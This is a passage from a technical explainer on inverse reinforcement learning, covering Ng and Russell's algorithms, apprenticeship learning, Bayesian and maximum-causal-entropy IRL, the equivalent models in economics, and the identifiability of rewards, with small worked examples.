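If candidate 1 is the random starting policy, the first linear program compares the top two rows. The demonstrator spends more time at home and on the bus than the random policy does, and less at the beach, so the weights are 1, 1 and −1. So far the observer has learned only that the person avoids the beach. Under these weights, staying at home is as good as riding back and forth. If the planner returns staying at home, that policy becomes candidate 2, and the next program must also find weights that make the demonstrator's behaviour better than staying at home. The new weights are −1 for home, 1 for the bus and −1 for the beach. The observer now infers that the person likes riding the bus, and the best policy is to ride out and back, because nobody can stay on this bus for two hours in a row.

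The recordings never show anyone staying on the bus or spending a second hour at home. Both candidate rows came from the simulator. Suppose the simulator wrongly modelled the bus as driving in circles, so that a passenger who goes on stays on the bus. Candidate 1 would then spend 1 discounted hour at home and 4 on the bus. The same two comparisons would give home and the bus equal weights, because a real bus enthusiast would never get off.

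The algorithm replaces the table of transition probabilities with a simulator, which only has to produce a next state when given a state and an action. A simulator is often much easier to obtain than the table. For example, a flight simulator can produce next states without anyone writing down a transition probability. But running a simulator repeatedly with the same state and action would recover the corresponding row of the table to any desired accuracy, so the observer still relies on the same information.

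In principle, the real environment can replace the simulator if the observer can act in it. An engineer can test candidate policies on the robot that will eventually do the task, although a policy suited to a partly learned reward might break the robot. This option is not available to a biologist studying bees, who cannot make a bee follow a candidate policy.

The algorithm also takes a lot of computation, because every round requires solving a complete forward problem. Parr calls it "not very practical/efficient but still important first step". Later methods kept the loop of guessing a reward, planning and comparing, but used different ways to make the guess.

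### The experiments

Ng and Russell tested the algorithms on small artificial tasks with a known reward, so that they could compare the inferred reward with the true one. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, Shaz-5 describes the three tasks and reimplements them in code.

The first task is a 5-by-5 grid. The agent starts in the lower-left corner and heads for the upper-right corner, where the run ends. It can move in the four compass directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. The algorithm for small state spaces was given the policy and the dynamics, and the goal was to recover the structure of the reward. The Gradient shows a true reward that is non-zero in only one square, and the inferred rewards became simpler as λ increased. Shaz-5 trained an agent on the task and inferred a reward that closely approximated the true one.

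This task suits the L1 penalty, which favours the kind of reward that the experimenters had chosen. It suits the margin term less well. On the diagonal between the two corners, going up and going right are equally good under the true reward, by symmetry. The observed policy has to take one of them, and the margin term then favours a reward that makes this arbitrary choice strictly better.

The second task is the *mountain car*, a standard reinforcement learning problem in which a car must reach the top of a hill. The state is the car's position and velocity, both continuous, and the true reward is −1 for every step until the car arrives, without discounting. According to *IRL Experiment on Mountain Car*, a set of notes on another reimplementation, Ng and Russell built a transition model by dividing the state space into a 120 by 120 grid. They used 5,000 states in the linear program and represented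 the reward as a weighted sum of 26 evenly spaced bell-shaped functions of position.

Shaz-5 reports that this set-up produces a reward with the same structure as the true one. Restricting the reward to depend only on position helped, because the true reward changes only when the car reaches a certain place. An observer who did not know the task could not have been sure that velocity was irrelevant.

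The third task tests the trajectory algorithm on a continuous version of the grid. The agent moves around a 1-by-1 square, and each action moves it 0.2 in one of four directions, plus some noise. The true reward is 1 in the corner where both coordinates are at least 0.8, and 0 elsewhere. Reaching that corner does not end the run, so the agent can stay there and keep collecting reward. The features are two-dimensional bell-shaped functions spread over the square. Shaz-5 describes the solutions as "reasonable", a weaker verdict than for the other two tasks.

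These results show that the algorithms can work when the observer has good information about the dynamics. In the grid world the model was exact, and in the mountain car the model's main error came from dividing the state space into cells. None of the three designs includes an observer who is mistaken about what an action does.

### Open questions in 2000

Ng and Russell wanted rewards that are both simple and easy to learn from, but these aims can conflict. A reward that is zero everywhere except at the beach is as simple as possible, but a program learning by trial and error would get no guidance from it until it happened to reach the beach. A reward that also gave some credit for getting on the bus would be more complicated but quicker to learn from.

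Ng and Russell also asked how to deal with noise in the states and in the demonstrator's choice of actions. The trajectory algorithm averages over chance events in the environment, but it assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. The Gradient highlights suboptimal demonstrators as an important problem that Ng and Russell left open, since human experts are rarely optimal.

For behaviour that is very far from optimal, Ng and Russell suggested looking for "locally consistent" rewards, meaning that each explains the behaviour in one region of the state space. Zhu and colleagues' method for animals with conflicting subgoals is similar, but it divides the recording by time rather than by region.

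## Later methods that plan repeatedly with a known model

The best-known successors to Ng and Russell's trajectory algorithm also alternate between guessing a reward and planning for it, and also assume that the observer can predict where any policy would lead. They differ in how they choose among the many rewards that fit the observed behaviour and how they treat a demonstrator who makes mistakes.

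### Matching feature expectations

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) aimed to find a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward, whether or not the method recovers that reward. As before, the reward is a weighted sum of k features with unknown weights w, and a policy's value is the sum of its feature expectations μ(π) with the same weights.

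Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value, whatever the weights. An imitator that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations μ_E has the same value as the demonstrator, even if nobody learns w. If their feature expectations are at most ε apart, and the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, their values differ by at most ε.

The algorithm runs as follows.

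1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations. *This uses the transition model or a simulator.*
2. Find the weights, with squares adding up to at most 1, that give the demonstrator the largest possible lead t over the best candidate so far.
3. Stop if t is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, plan the best policy for those weights. *This uses the transition model.*
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, *again with the transition model*, add the policy to the candidates and return to step 2.

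Step 2 maximises the smallest lead, whereas Ng and Russell maximised a sum over all the candidates. The algorithm also has a proper stopping rule: it stops when no choice of weights puts the demonstrator more than ε ahead of every candidate. At least one candidate then comes within ε of the demonstrator under the true weights. The user can inspect the candidates and pick one, or mix them by choosing a policy at random, with fixed probabilities, at the start of each run and following it to the end. Some mixture comes within ε of the demonstrator's feature expectations.

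A mixture of policies can match the demonstrator's totals without behaving like the demonstrator. For example, the occupant of the heated room who presses the button every hour out of habit can expect 2.86 discounted hours of warmth, starting from a warm room with γ = 0.8. An imitator could keep the room warm for good on three runs out of seven, and cool it and keep it cold on the other four. It would average the same 2.86 hours, so no reward based on temperature could distinguish the two.

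Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows with the number of features and not with the number of states. They also showed how many recorded trajectories are enough to come within ε of the demonstrator with probability 1 − δ:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

By this formula, coming within 0.5 of the demonstrator with 95% probability would take about 2,900 trajectories in the town with three places. This is a worst-case figure, and the experiments needed far fewer.

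In one experiment, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car on a motorway for two minutes in each of five styles. The car moved faster than all the other traffic, and the driver could only choose a lane or leave the road. Fifteen features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and the researchers then picked a policy by inspection. The table gives the results for three of the styles, with collisions and lane use as shares of driving time.

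| Style | Collisions, demonstrated | Collisions, learned | Right lane, demonstrated | Right lane, learned | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.08 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Stay in the middle lane, ignore other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The weights make sense, although the theory doesn't guarantee anything about them. The weight on collisions is negative for the careful driver, positive for the aggressive one and close to zero for the one who ignored other cars. But there was no true reward to score the policies against, and a person chose the final policy in each case.

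Abbeel and Ng also ran the algorithm on a 128-by-128 grid with a few rewarding regions. The algorithm approached the demonstrator's performance after a handful of trajectories, far fewer than were needed by methods that copied the demonstrator's actions. However, part of this advantage came from planning with the grid's exact transition model, which the copying methods did not use.

### Maximum-margin planning

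In 2006 Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich proposed *maximum-margin planning*. Rawat and Rust describe it as a refinement of Ng and Russell's margin, in which the demonstrator has to beat very different alternatives by more than similar ones. For example, a route that differs from the demonstrated one by a single street may be almost as good, but a route through another part of town has to be clearly worse. The method needs a planner that can find the best policy for any proposed reward, so it relies on the transition model as its predecessors do.

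Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the method works poorly when no reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than all other behaviour. This happens often, because people make mistakes and the recorded state leaves out things that influenced them. The methods in the rest of this section allow for these mistakes and missing information by assigning a probability to every action.

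### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give every possible reward function a probability and update these probabilities with each observed action. They assume that the demonstrator is more likely to take an action the higher its value:

P(a|s,R) = exp(α Q\*(s,a,R)) / Σ_b exp(α Q\*(s,b,R))

Here Q\* is the value of taking the action now and acting optimally afterwards, so computing it requires the transition model. The number α expresses how reliable the demonstrator is. With α = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and with a very large α they almost never take an inferior action. Multiplying the probabilities of all the observed actions gives the *likelihood* of the record. Bayes' theorem combines it with a *prior* P(R), the probability of each reward before seeing any behaviour, to give the *posterior*:

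P(R|record) ∝ P(R) × Π P(a_i|s_i,R)

Suppose the observer of the heated room considers only two rewards the occupant might get for each warm hour, 1 or −1, and at first thinks them equally likely. If α = 1, someone who likes warmth presses in a cold room with probability 0.68, and someone who dislikes it does so with probability 0.32. After four choices that favour warmth, the odds that the occupant likes warmth are 20 to 1, the same as after five choices that favour it and one that doesn't. Ng and Russell's inequalities, by contrast, rule out the correct reward if the occupant makes a single mistake.

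The sum in the denominator depends on R, so an implementation should compute it for each R. Ramachandran and Amir treat it as a constant that they can ignore, but without it, adding 1 to every reward would make any record look more likely, even though the behaviour would stay the same.

The prior determines which rewards the observer favours among those that explain the behaviour equally well. A *Laplacian* prior, proportional to exp(−|R(s)|/2σ) in each state, is suitable if most states probably have a reward near zero. Its logarithm is −|R(s)|/2σ plus a constant, so the most probable reward under this prior maximises the log-likelihood minus a penalty on the sizes of the rewards, which is Ng and Russell's L1 penalty. A narrower prior corresponds to a larger λ. Ramachandran and Amir conclude that Ng and Russell's algorithm for a fully known policy returns the most probable reward under a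 Laplacian prior.

This reading shows that the penalty is an assumption about what rewards are like, which an observer can defend or replace. The margin term fits this reading less well. With the denominator included, increasing a margin that is already large barely raises the likelihood, but it still raises Ng and Russell's sum of margins.

The posterior may also have several peaks, and the most probable reward then gives little information about the others. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the average reward under the posterior. They prove that an imitator minimises the expected loss from not knowing the true reward by planning for this average.

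### Maximum causal entropy: the problem and its solution

Many policies can match a demonstrator's feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng gave no principle for choosing among them. Ziebart and colleagues chose the matching policy with the greatest *entropy*, a measure of randomness. A choice with probabilities p has entropy −Σ p log p, which is 0.69 for an even choice between two actions, 0.33 for a 90–10 split and 0 when one action is certain. Maximising entropy avoids adding any preference that the data do not require.

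The version for random transitions comes from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. It looks for the policy π that maximises the *causal entropy*

E[ Σ_t γ^t × (−log π(a_t|s_t)) ]

subject to

E[ Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t,a_t) ] = μ_E

with the action probabilities in each state adding up to 1. Both expectations are over what happens when the agent follows π, so both depend on P(s'|s,a). Ziebart and colleagues also prove that this policy gives the best worst-case predictions, as measured by the logarithm of the probability assigned to each action, among all policies when the only facts known are the dynamics and the feature expectations.

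The standard way to solve such a problem is to put a price θ_i on each feature, called a Lagrange multiplier. For fixed prices, the policy has to maximise the expected discounted sum of

θ·φ(s,a) − log π(a|s)

The first term has the form of a reward, so the multipliers θ are the weights of the inferred reward r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a). The second term is a bonus for randomness.

At the last step there is no future to consider. The agent maximises Σ π(a|s) [r(s,a) − log π(a|s)], and calculus gives probabilities proportional to exp(r(s,a)). Substituting them back gives a best total of log Σ exp(r(s,a)). One step earlier, the agent adds the discounted value of the next state to the reward and solves the same problem again. This leads to the *soft Bellman equations*:

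Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')

V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a))

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

The only change from the ordinary Bellman equation is that log Σ exp, a softened maximum, replaces the maximum. If one action is worth far more than the others, V is very close to that action's value. If two actions are both worth 3, V is 3.69, because the agent also receives the bonus for an even choice. The resulting policy is called *soft-optimal*. The action values can also be divided by a *temperature*, here 1, before taking exponentials. A higher temperature makes the choices more random.

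### The algorithm, step by step

To find the weights, the observer starts with a guess and repeats a cycle. The version here has T time steps, numbered from 0.

| Step | Calculation | Uses P(s'\|s,a)? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated totals | Average the discounted features over the recordings to get μ_E (once only) | No |
| Backward pass | From the last step to the first, compute Q and V with the soft Bellman equations | Yes, to average V over the next states |
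| Policy | Set π_t(a\|s) = exp(Q_t(s,a) − V_t(s)) | No |
| Forward pass | From the first step to the last, compute the chance D_t(s) of being in each state | Yes, to move the probabilities forward |
| Predicted totals | Add up γ^t D_t(s) π_t(a\|s) φ(s,a) over all times, states and actions | No |
| Gradient | Subtract the predicted totals from μ_E | No |
| Update | Add a small multiple of the gradient to θ and return to the backward pass | No |

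The forward pass starts from the known distribution of first states and applies

D_{t+1}(s') = Σ_s Σ_a D_t(s) π_t(a|s) P(s'|s,a)

Except for calculating μ_E, which uses the recordings directly, the steps marked "No" still depend on the model indirectly because they use the results of the two passes. Finding the weights is a convex problem, so any locally best solution is also the best overall.

Suppose the occupant of the heated room makes the choice that favours warmth nine times in ten. Starting from a warm room, they can expect 4.63 discounted hours of warmth. Warmth is the only feature, so the search has one weight to find. With no time limit and each update equal to the whole gradient, the search goes as follows.

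| Weight on warmth | Chance of pressing when cold | Predicted hours of warmth | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 3.13 | 1.50 |
| 1.50 | 0.75 | 4.08 | 0.54 |
| 2.04 | 0.82 | 4.33 | 0.29 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 2.93 | 0.90 | 4.63 | 0 |

Earlier, the observer could infer that the occupant preferred warmth but not how strongly. Now the observer can also infer the strength of the preference, relative to the assumed temperature, from how often the occupant makes mistakes. An occupant who errs one time in a hundred would get a weight of 6.13. If the occupant never erred, no finite weight would fit best, because the predictions would keep improving as the weight grew.

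The method also infers preferences from behaviour that has nothing to do with them. For the person who presses every hour out of habit, it infers a slight dislike of warmth if the recordings start in a warm room, and a slight liking for warmth if they start in a cold one.

### Two routes to the same gradient

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same gradient another way, by assuming that the demonstrator follows the soft-optimal policy and looking for the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. This approach also works for rewards that are not weighted sums of features, such as those computed by a neural network, though the maximum-entropy justification then no longer applies.

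The two derivations agree only if the recorded transitions follow the model. Gleave and Toyer give this condition because a small sample will not follow the model exactly, but it matters more when the model is wrong. Suppose the observer is watching the occupant who errs one time in ten, and wrongly believes that the electrician has rewired the room so that pressing keeps the temperature as it is and waiting tends to change it. Matching the recorded hours of warmth gives a weight of 2.93, as before. Maximising the probability of the recorded actions gives −2.93, because in the observer's model someone who presses in a cold room wants it to stay cold.

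Each answer contradicts part of the record. The first implies that the occupant usually waits when the room is cold, and the second implies that the room is usually cold. An observer who compared the predictions with both the actions and the temperatures would notice that the model was wrong.

Ziebart and colleagues tested causal entropy in a helicopter simulator whose dynamics they knew. They took the optimal controller for hovering, added noise to its actions, and recorded five flights of 100 time steps each. A controller trained by maximum-margin planning did badly, because no cost function had an optimal flight that matched the noisy ones. The optimal controller for the cost function inferred with causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations. The test suited the method, since the demonstrator was an optimal controller with random errors.

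### Why the 2008 version favours risk

In the first version of the method, Ziebart and colleagues assign a probability to each whole trajectory. When each action has only one possible outcome, this probability is proportional to the exponential of the trajectory's total reward. When outcomes are random, they multiply that exponential by the probability of each transition in the trajectory. They present the result as an approximation for cases where randomness in the transitions has little effect on behaviour.

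The difference shows up in the backward pass. In the trajectory version, the value of an action is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log Σ P(s'|s,a) exp(V(s'))

leaving out discounting. The causal version averages V itself. Averaging the exponentials gives far more weight to the best outcomes, so the trajectory version overvalues gambles.

Gleave and Toyer simplify an example from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe path of two steps, or try a short cut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. With γ = 0.8 and rewards received on arrival, the safe path is worth 0.8 and the short cut −49.5. The causal version predicts that the agent almost never takes the short cut. The trajectory version values the short cut at 0.31, because it subtracts only log 2, or 0.69, from the value of the goal to account for the 50% chance of reaching it. It therefore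 predicts that the agent takes the short cut 38% of the time. It also predicts that almost all of these attempts reach the goal, which no policy could achieve.

An observer solving the inverse problem therefore cannot attribute caution to the bad state's reward. The predicted 38% would be the same whether that state were worth −1,000 or −1,000,000. If nearly everyone in the recordings takes the safe path, the observer has to change some other reward to account for it, even though the danger is the real reason.

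The choice of entropy has a similar effect. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a whole trajectory is the sum of the randomness of the agent's choices and the randomness of the environment's responses. Maximising this sum rewards the agent for taking actions with unpredictable results. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the environment's contribution "bonus entropy". Causal entropy counts only the randomness of each action, given what the agent knows when choosing it. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains that "causal" means an action can depend on past states but not future ones.

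The two versions agree when transitions are deterministic, so the bias did not affect the application that motivated the 2008 paper, taxi routes on a road network with predictable turns. But the simpler formula has persisted. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) corrects an earlier claim that this formula also solves the causal problem when transitions are random, and shows that its rewards must be replaced with soft action values.

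### The same equations in economics

Economists had used almost the same model for two decades. In Rust's study of Harold Zurcher, the reward for an action is r(s,a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a *shock* that Zurcher sees and the researcher does not. For example, a mechanic may have told him that an engine sounded wrong. Zurcher always takes the best action given everything he knows, but his choices look random to someone who sees only the mileage.

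Rust assumed that the shocks are independent from month to month and across actions, and that they follow a bell-like but lopsided curve called the Gumbel or extreme value distribution. The chance that an action comes out best then has a simple formula, the *multinomial logit*:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

where σ is the spread of the shocks. The expected value of the best action is σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ). With σ = 1 these are the soft Bellman equations, and σ plays the part of the temperature. Rawat and Rust call the two models "nearly isomorphic". Maximising the probability of the recorded choices gives the same estimates in both.

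The two fields nevertheless interpret the randomness differently. For economists, it comes from influences the observer cannot see, and the entropy term equals the average benefit the agent gets from responding to them. In the entropy model, the agent directly prefers to mix its actions. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the randomness of their own policies, and it seems more natural to treat the entropy term as a convenient way of modelling imperfect behaviour. Bayesian IRL instead treats departures from the best action as mistakes.

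The first two interpretations imply the same choice probabilities, so choice data cannot distinguish them. The difference matters to an engineer who wants to automate the heater. A machine that always heats a cold room is an improvement if the occupant sometimes leaves the room unheated by mistake, but it will heat an empty room if the occupant left the heater off because they were about to go out.

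Bayesian IRL can give different probabilities, because its Q\* assumes that the demonstrator will act perfectly from the next step on. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with two places connected by three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. The Bayesian model splits travellers evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The entropy model gives each route a third, because a second good option further on raises the soft value of the shared stretch. In Rust's terms, a traveller with two options left has two chances of a favourable shock. This argument is less convincing if the two routes are nearly identical, since a shock that affects one would probably affect the other.

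### The cost of planning for every trial reward

These methods have to solve a new planning problem for each reward they try. The driving experiment required solving 30 per style. The gradient search for causal entropy needs one backward and one forward pass for every update, and Bayesian IRL needs new action values for every reward it samples from the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir reduce the work by changing the reward in small steps and keeping the old policy until it stops being optimal. Even so, Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that Bayesian IRL had worked only in relatively simple environments.

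According to Rawat and Rust, the number of operations in one sweep of the Bellman equation is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Each sweep multiplies the error by γ, so cutting the error to a thousandth takes 31 sweeps with γ = 0.8 but 688 with γ = 0.99. Policy iteration, a faster method, needs only a few rounds, but the number of operations per round grows with the cube of the number of states.

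The mountain car's 120-by-120 grid has 14,400 states, so a full sweep involves about 207 million possible transitions for each action. There are far fewer to consider if each action can lead to only a few states. But a problem with four continuous variables, each divided into 120 intervals, would have about 207 million states. Bellman called this growth in the number of states the *curse of dimensionality*.

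Economists had the same problem, since Rust's procedure also solves the planning problem again for every trial value of the parameters. In 1993 Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid this repetition when the reward is a weighted sum of features. They estimate the demonstrator's action probabilities directly from the data. Then they compute the discounted total of each feature that would follow each action if the demonstrator kept acting with those probabilities. Like Ng and Russell's value functions for each feature, these totals do not depend on the weights, so the researcher computes them once and reuses them for every trial reward.

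The shortcut makes the estimates less precise because errors in the estimated action probabilities carry over into the totals. It also still requires a transition model, P(s'|s,a), to compute what follows each action. Later methods reduce computation further by using sampled transitions instead of full planning.

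## What behaviour in one environment leaves undetermined

Even with unlimited computation, endless recordings and an exact transition model, the observer cannot determine the reward. If the demonstrator never errs, Ng and Russell's inequalities leave a cone of candidate rewards. A soft-optimal demonstrator's behaviour reveals much more, and in the heated room it was enough to calculate how strongly the occupant liked warmth. But that calculation assumed that the occupant cared only about the temperature, and without that assumption the behaviour no longer determines a unique value.

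Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what remains unknown. They assume that the demonstrator is soft-optimal and that the observer knows the discount factor γ and the temperature λ. Such a demonstrator takes every action some of the time. If it is also possible to get from any state to any other, the observer can learn from a long enough recording how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, π(a|s), and how often each next state follows, P(s'|s,a). Only the reward f(s,a) is then unknown.

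### One reward for every value function

Take any function v that assigns a number to each state. According to Cao and colleagues' first theorem, exactly one reward makes the observed policy soft-optimal and gives it v as its soft value function:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s') + v(s)

Under any reward, a soft-optimal policy satisfies λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). If we write Q as the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, set V equal to v and solve for the reward, we get the formula, so no other reward makes π soft-optimal with value function v.

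It remains to check that this reward works. With f as above, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state comes to λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Putting this into the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation gives

λ log Σ_a exp( log π(a|s) + v(s)/λ ) = v(s) + λ log Σ_a π(a|s) = v(s)

because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. So v solves the soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution when γ is below 1. Cao and colleagues prove this last point directly. They look at the states where v and the true value function differ most, and show that discounting would make the largest gap smaller than itself unless it were zero.

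The observer can therefore choose v freely and still explain the behaviour. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state. One of them doesn't matter, because adding a constant to v only adds a constant to the reward. The heated room has four rewards and two independent probabilities, so apart from the constant, one number remains undetermined however long the observer watches.

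Cao and colleagues also ran the inference on a randomly generated problem with ten states and five actions. They gave the program the exact policy and transition model and started it from six random guesses. It reproduced the demonstrator's action probabilities to within about a ten-thousandth, but the rewards it found were wrong. More data could not have helped, because the exact policy is equivalent to an infinite sample of behaviour.

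### A reward that only restates the behaviour

The simplest choice is v = 0, which gives

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s)

This reward does not depend on the transition model, so someone who knows nothing about the environment can compute it from the action frequencies alone, and it fits the behaviour perfectly. Rawat and Rust call it the "trivial estimator".

In a simple example, the environment has two states, A and B. From either state, action a1 always leads to B and a2 always leads to A. The demonstrator gets a reward of 1 in B and 0 in A, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The same choices are open from both states, so being in B is worth 1 more than being in A. After discounting, the value of a1 is 0.9 higher than that of a2, and the demonstrator takes a1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.9)), or about 0.71. The table gives the true reward and two others that produce the same behaviour.

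| State and action | True reward | v = 0 | v = 1 in A, 0 in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a1 | 0 | −0.34 | 0.66 |
| A, a2 | 0 | −1.24 | −1.14 |
| B, a1 | 1 | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| B, a2 | 1 | −1.24 | −2.14 |

The middle column describes someone who doesn't care which state they are in and enjoys a1 more than a2. The last column describes someone who prefers A to B by 1 whichever action they take, but enjoys a1 so much that they keep ending up in B.

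In the middle column, a1 is 0.9 higher than a2. This difference is the discounted advantage of arriving in B, so the log-policy reward includes a consequence of a1 as if it were part of the immediate reward for a1. In general, the log-policy reward equals the true reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state.

This reward fits the same policy under every possible transition model. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the observer has the right reward, or even the right transition model. The model matters only once the observer rules out such rewards.

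A demonstrator with the log-policy reward would find every state equally valuable, so it would have no reason to consider anything beyond its current choice. Cao and colleagues suggest that maximum-entropy methods based on whole trajectories tacitly assume such a short-sighted demonstrator. That claim seems too strong for deterministic environments, where, as they accept in their appendix, the trajectory methods agree with soft-optimal planning.

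### Potential shaping

The terms containing v were already familiar from a different problem. Designers of reinforcement learning systems often add extra rewards to guide a program while it learns, and they want to do so without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a safe way to do it. The designer assigns a *potential* Φ(s) to each state and adds

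γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s'. Over a whole run these additions cancel. The agent gains γΦ(s') on entering a state and loses Φ(s') one step later, when the loss counts for γ times as much. All that remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the run started and not on anything the agent did.

In the town with the beach, a designer might give the bus a potential of 1 and the other places 0. With γ = 0.8, getting on the bus adds 0.8 to the reward. Getting off an hour later subtracts 1, which is discounted to 0.8 at the time of boarding, so the two cancel. If the designer added the bonus without the later subtraction, an agent could collect it repeatedly by riding out and back. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the paper, illustrates this kind of failure with an agent that drives in circles.

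In Cao and colleagues' theorem, each reward differs from the log-policy reward by v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s'), which is the shaping term with Φ = −v, averaged over the possible next states. A reward is therefore consistent with a soft-optimal demonstrator's behaviour in a known environment exactly when it equals the log-policy reward plus a shaping term of this form.

Which changes to a reward function preserve strictly optimal behaviour depends on the environment. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping terms are the only additions certain to preserve the best policy when nothing more is known about the environment. In a particular environment, many other changes also preserve it, such as making an already inferior action worse. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies.

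Shaping changes the total by the same amount for every policy, so the difference between two policies' totals from the same starting state is the same under all the consistent rewards. In all three columns of the table for the example with A and B, someone who starts in A and always takes a1 collects 9 more than someone who starts there and always takes a2. The observer can therefore rank every policy the demonstrator might have followed in this environment, and calculate the differences between them, without knowing what the demonstrator likes about any of them.

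To learn more, the observer can watch the same demonstrator in a second environment, if there is one. Otherwise the observer has to restrict in advance which reward functions to consider.

### Anchor actions

Economists often assume they already know the reward for one action in each state, and they call that action the anchor or normalising action. Rawat and Rust trace this approach to Hotz and Miller, to Rust, and to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar. This assumption supplies one fact per state, which is exactly as many as behaviour leaves undetermined.

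If a_s is the anchor in state s, then

V(s) = r(s,a_s) − λ log π(a_s|s) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a_s) V(s')

This is the Bellman equation of an agent that always takes the anchor action, with a correction that is larger the more rarely the demonstrator takes that action. Everything on the right except V is known, so the observer has n linear equations in n unknowns, with exactly one solution. Using this V as v in Cao and colleagues' formula gives the reward for every other action. Solving for V requires the transition model only for the anchor actions, while calculating the other rewards requires it for all the actions.

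Sometimes there is a natural anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serialised fiction, who can stop at any episode. The researchers assume that stopping brings no reward, then or later. The equation then simplifies to V(s) = −λ log π(stop|s), and the observer can calculate the value of each episode from the share of readers who stop there, without a transition model. With λ = 1, an episode that loses 5% of its readers has a value of 3.0, and one that loses 1% has a value of 4.6. But each value combines the pleasure of the current episode with the prospect of later ones, and separating the two still requires knowing what reading on leads to.

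Rawat and Rust warn that the assumption is "far from innocuous". Suppose the observer of A and B takes a2 as the anchor and sets its reward to zero in both states, when its true reward is 0 in A and 1 in B. The equations then give both states a value of 12.4 and a1 a reward of 0.9 in each. The observer wrongly concludes that the demonstrator likes a1 and is indifferent between A and B, yet the inferred reward reproduces the behaviour exactly. The recordings can't reveal the mistake, because whatever rewards the observer chooses for the anchors, some reward for the other actions will fit the recorded behaviour.

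The same thing could happen with the serial. Stopping frees a reader's evening for something else, and if the alternatives are better at weekends, more readers will stop then. An observer who fixes the reward for stopping at zero will infer that people enjoy reading less at weekends.

Rawat and Rust also mention a variant by van der Laan and colleagues, who assume that some known policy earns an average reward of zero in every state. This covers cases where no single action has a known reward but a typical mixture of actions does. The assumption can be wrong in the same undetectable way.

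Another common restriction is to write the reward as a formula with few unknown parameters, such as a weighted sum of features. This does not always remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues consider a one-dimensional system of the kind Kalman studied, with random noise added to both the system and the controls, and assume the reward is a quadratic function of the state and the action. Behaviour still leaves two free numbers in the reward, besides the constant.

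### Rewards that depend only on the state

Ng and Russell's original assumption, that the reward depends on the state and not on the action, is much more restrictive. The reward then cancels when the observer compares two actions a and b in the same state, which leaves

λ log [ π(a|s) / π(b|s) ] = γ Σ [ P(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,b) ] V(s')

The right-hand side contains the same difference between transition probabilities as Ng and Russell's condition, but this is an equation rather than an inequality. The observer solves these equations for V and then computes the reward.

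If the occupant of the heated room makes the choice that favours warmth nine times in ten, V has to be 3.66 higher for warmth than for cold. This gives the reward difference of 2.93 found earlier.

Unlike an anchor, this assumption can conflict with the observed behaviour. There are usually more equations than unknowns, so many policies have no explanation of this form. In the heated room, the choice of action changes the chance of warmth by 0.75 whether the room is cold or warm, so if the reward depends only on temperature, the occupant must choose correctly equally often in both cases. If they press in 80% of cold hours and wait in 95% of warm ones, no such reward fits. One explanation is that getting up to press the button is a nuisance, and a penalty of 0.78 per press would account for the difference. When the equations have no solution, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the values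 that make the reward depend on the action as little as possible.

Even when a solution exists, it may not be unique. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is unique, up to a constant, exactly when the differences between actions determine every difference in value between states. In a deterministic environment, two states are *linked* if some state has one action that leads to the first and another that leads to the second. The condition then holds exactly when chains of these links connect all the states.

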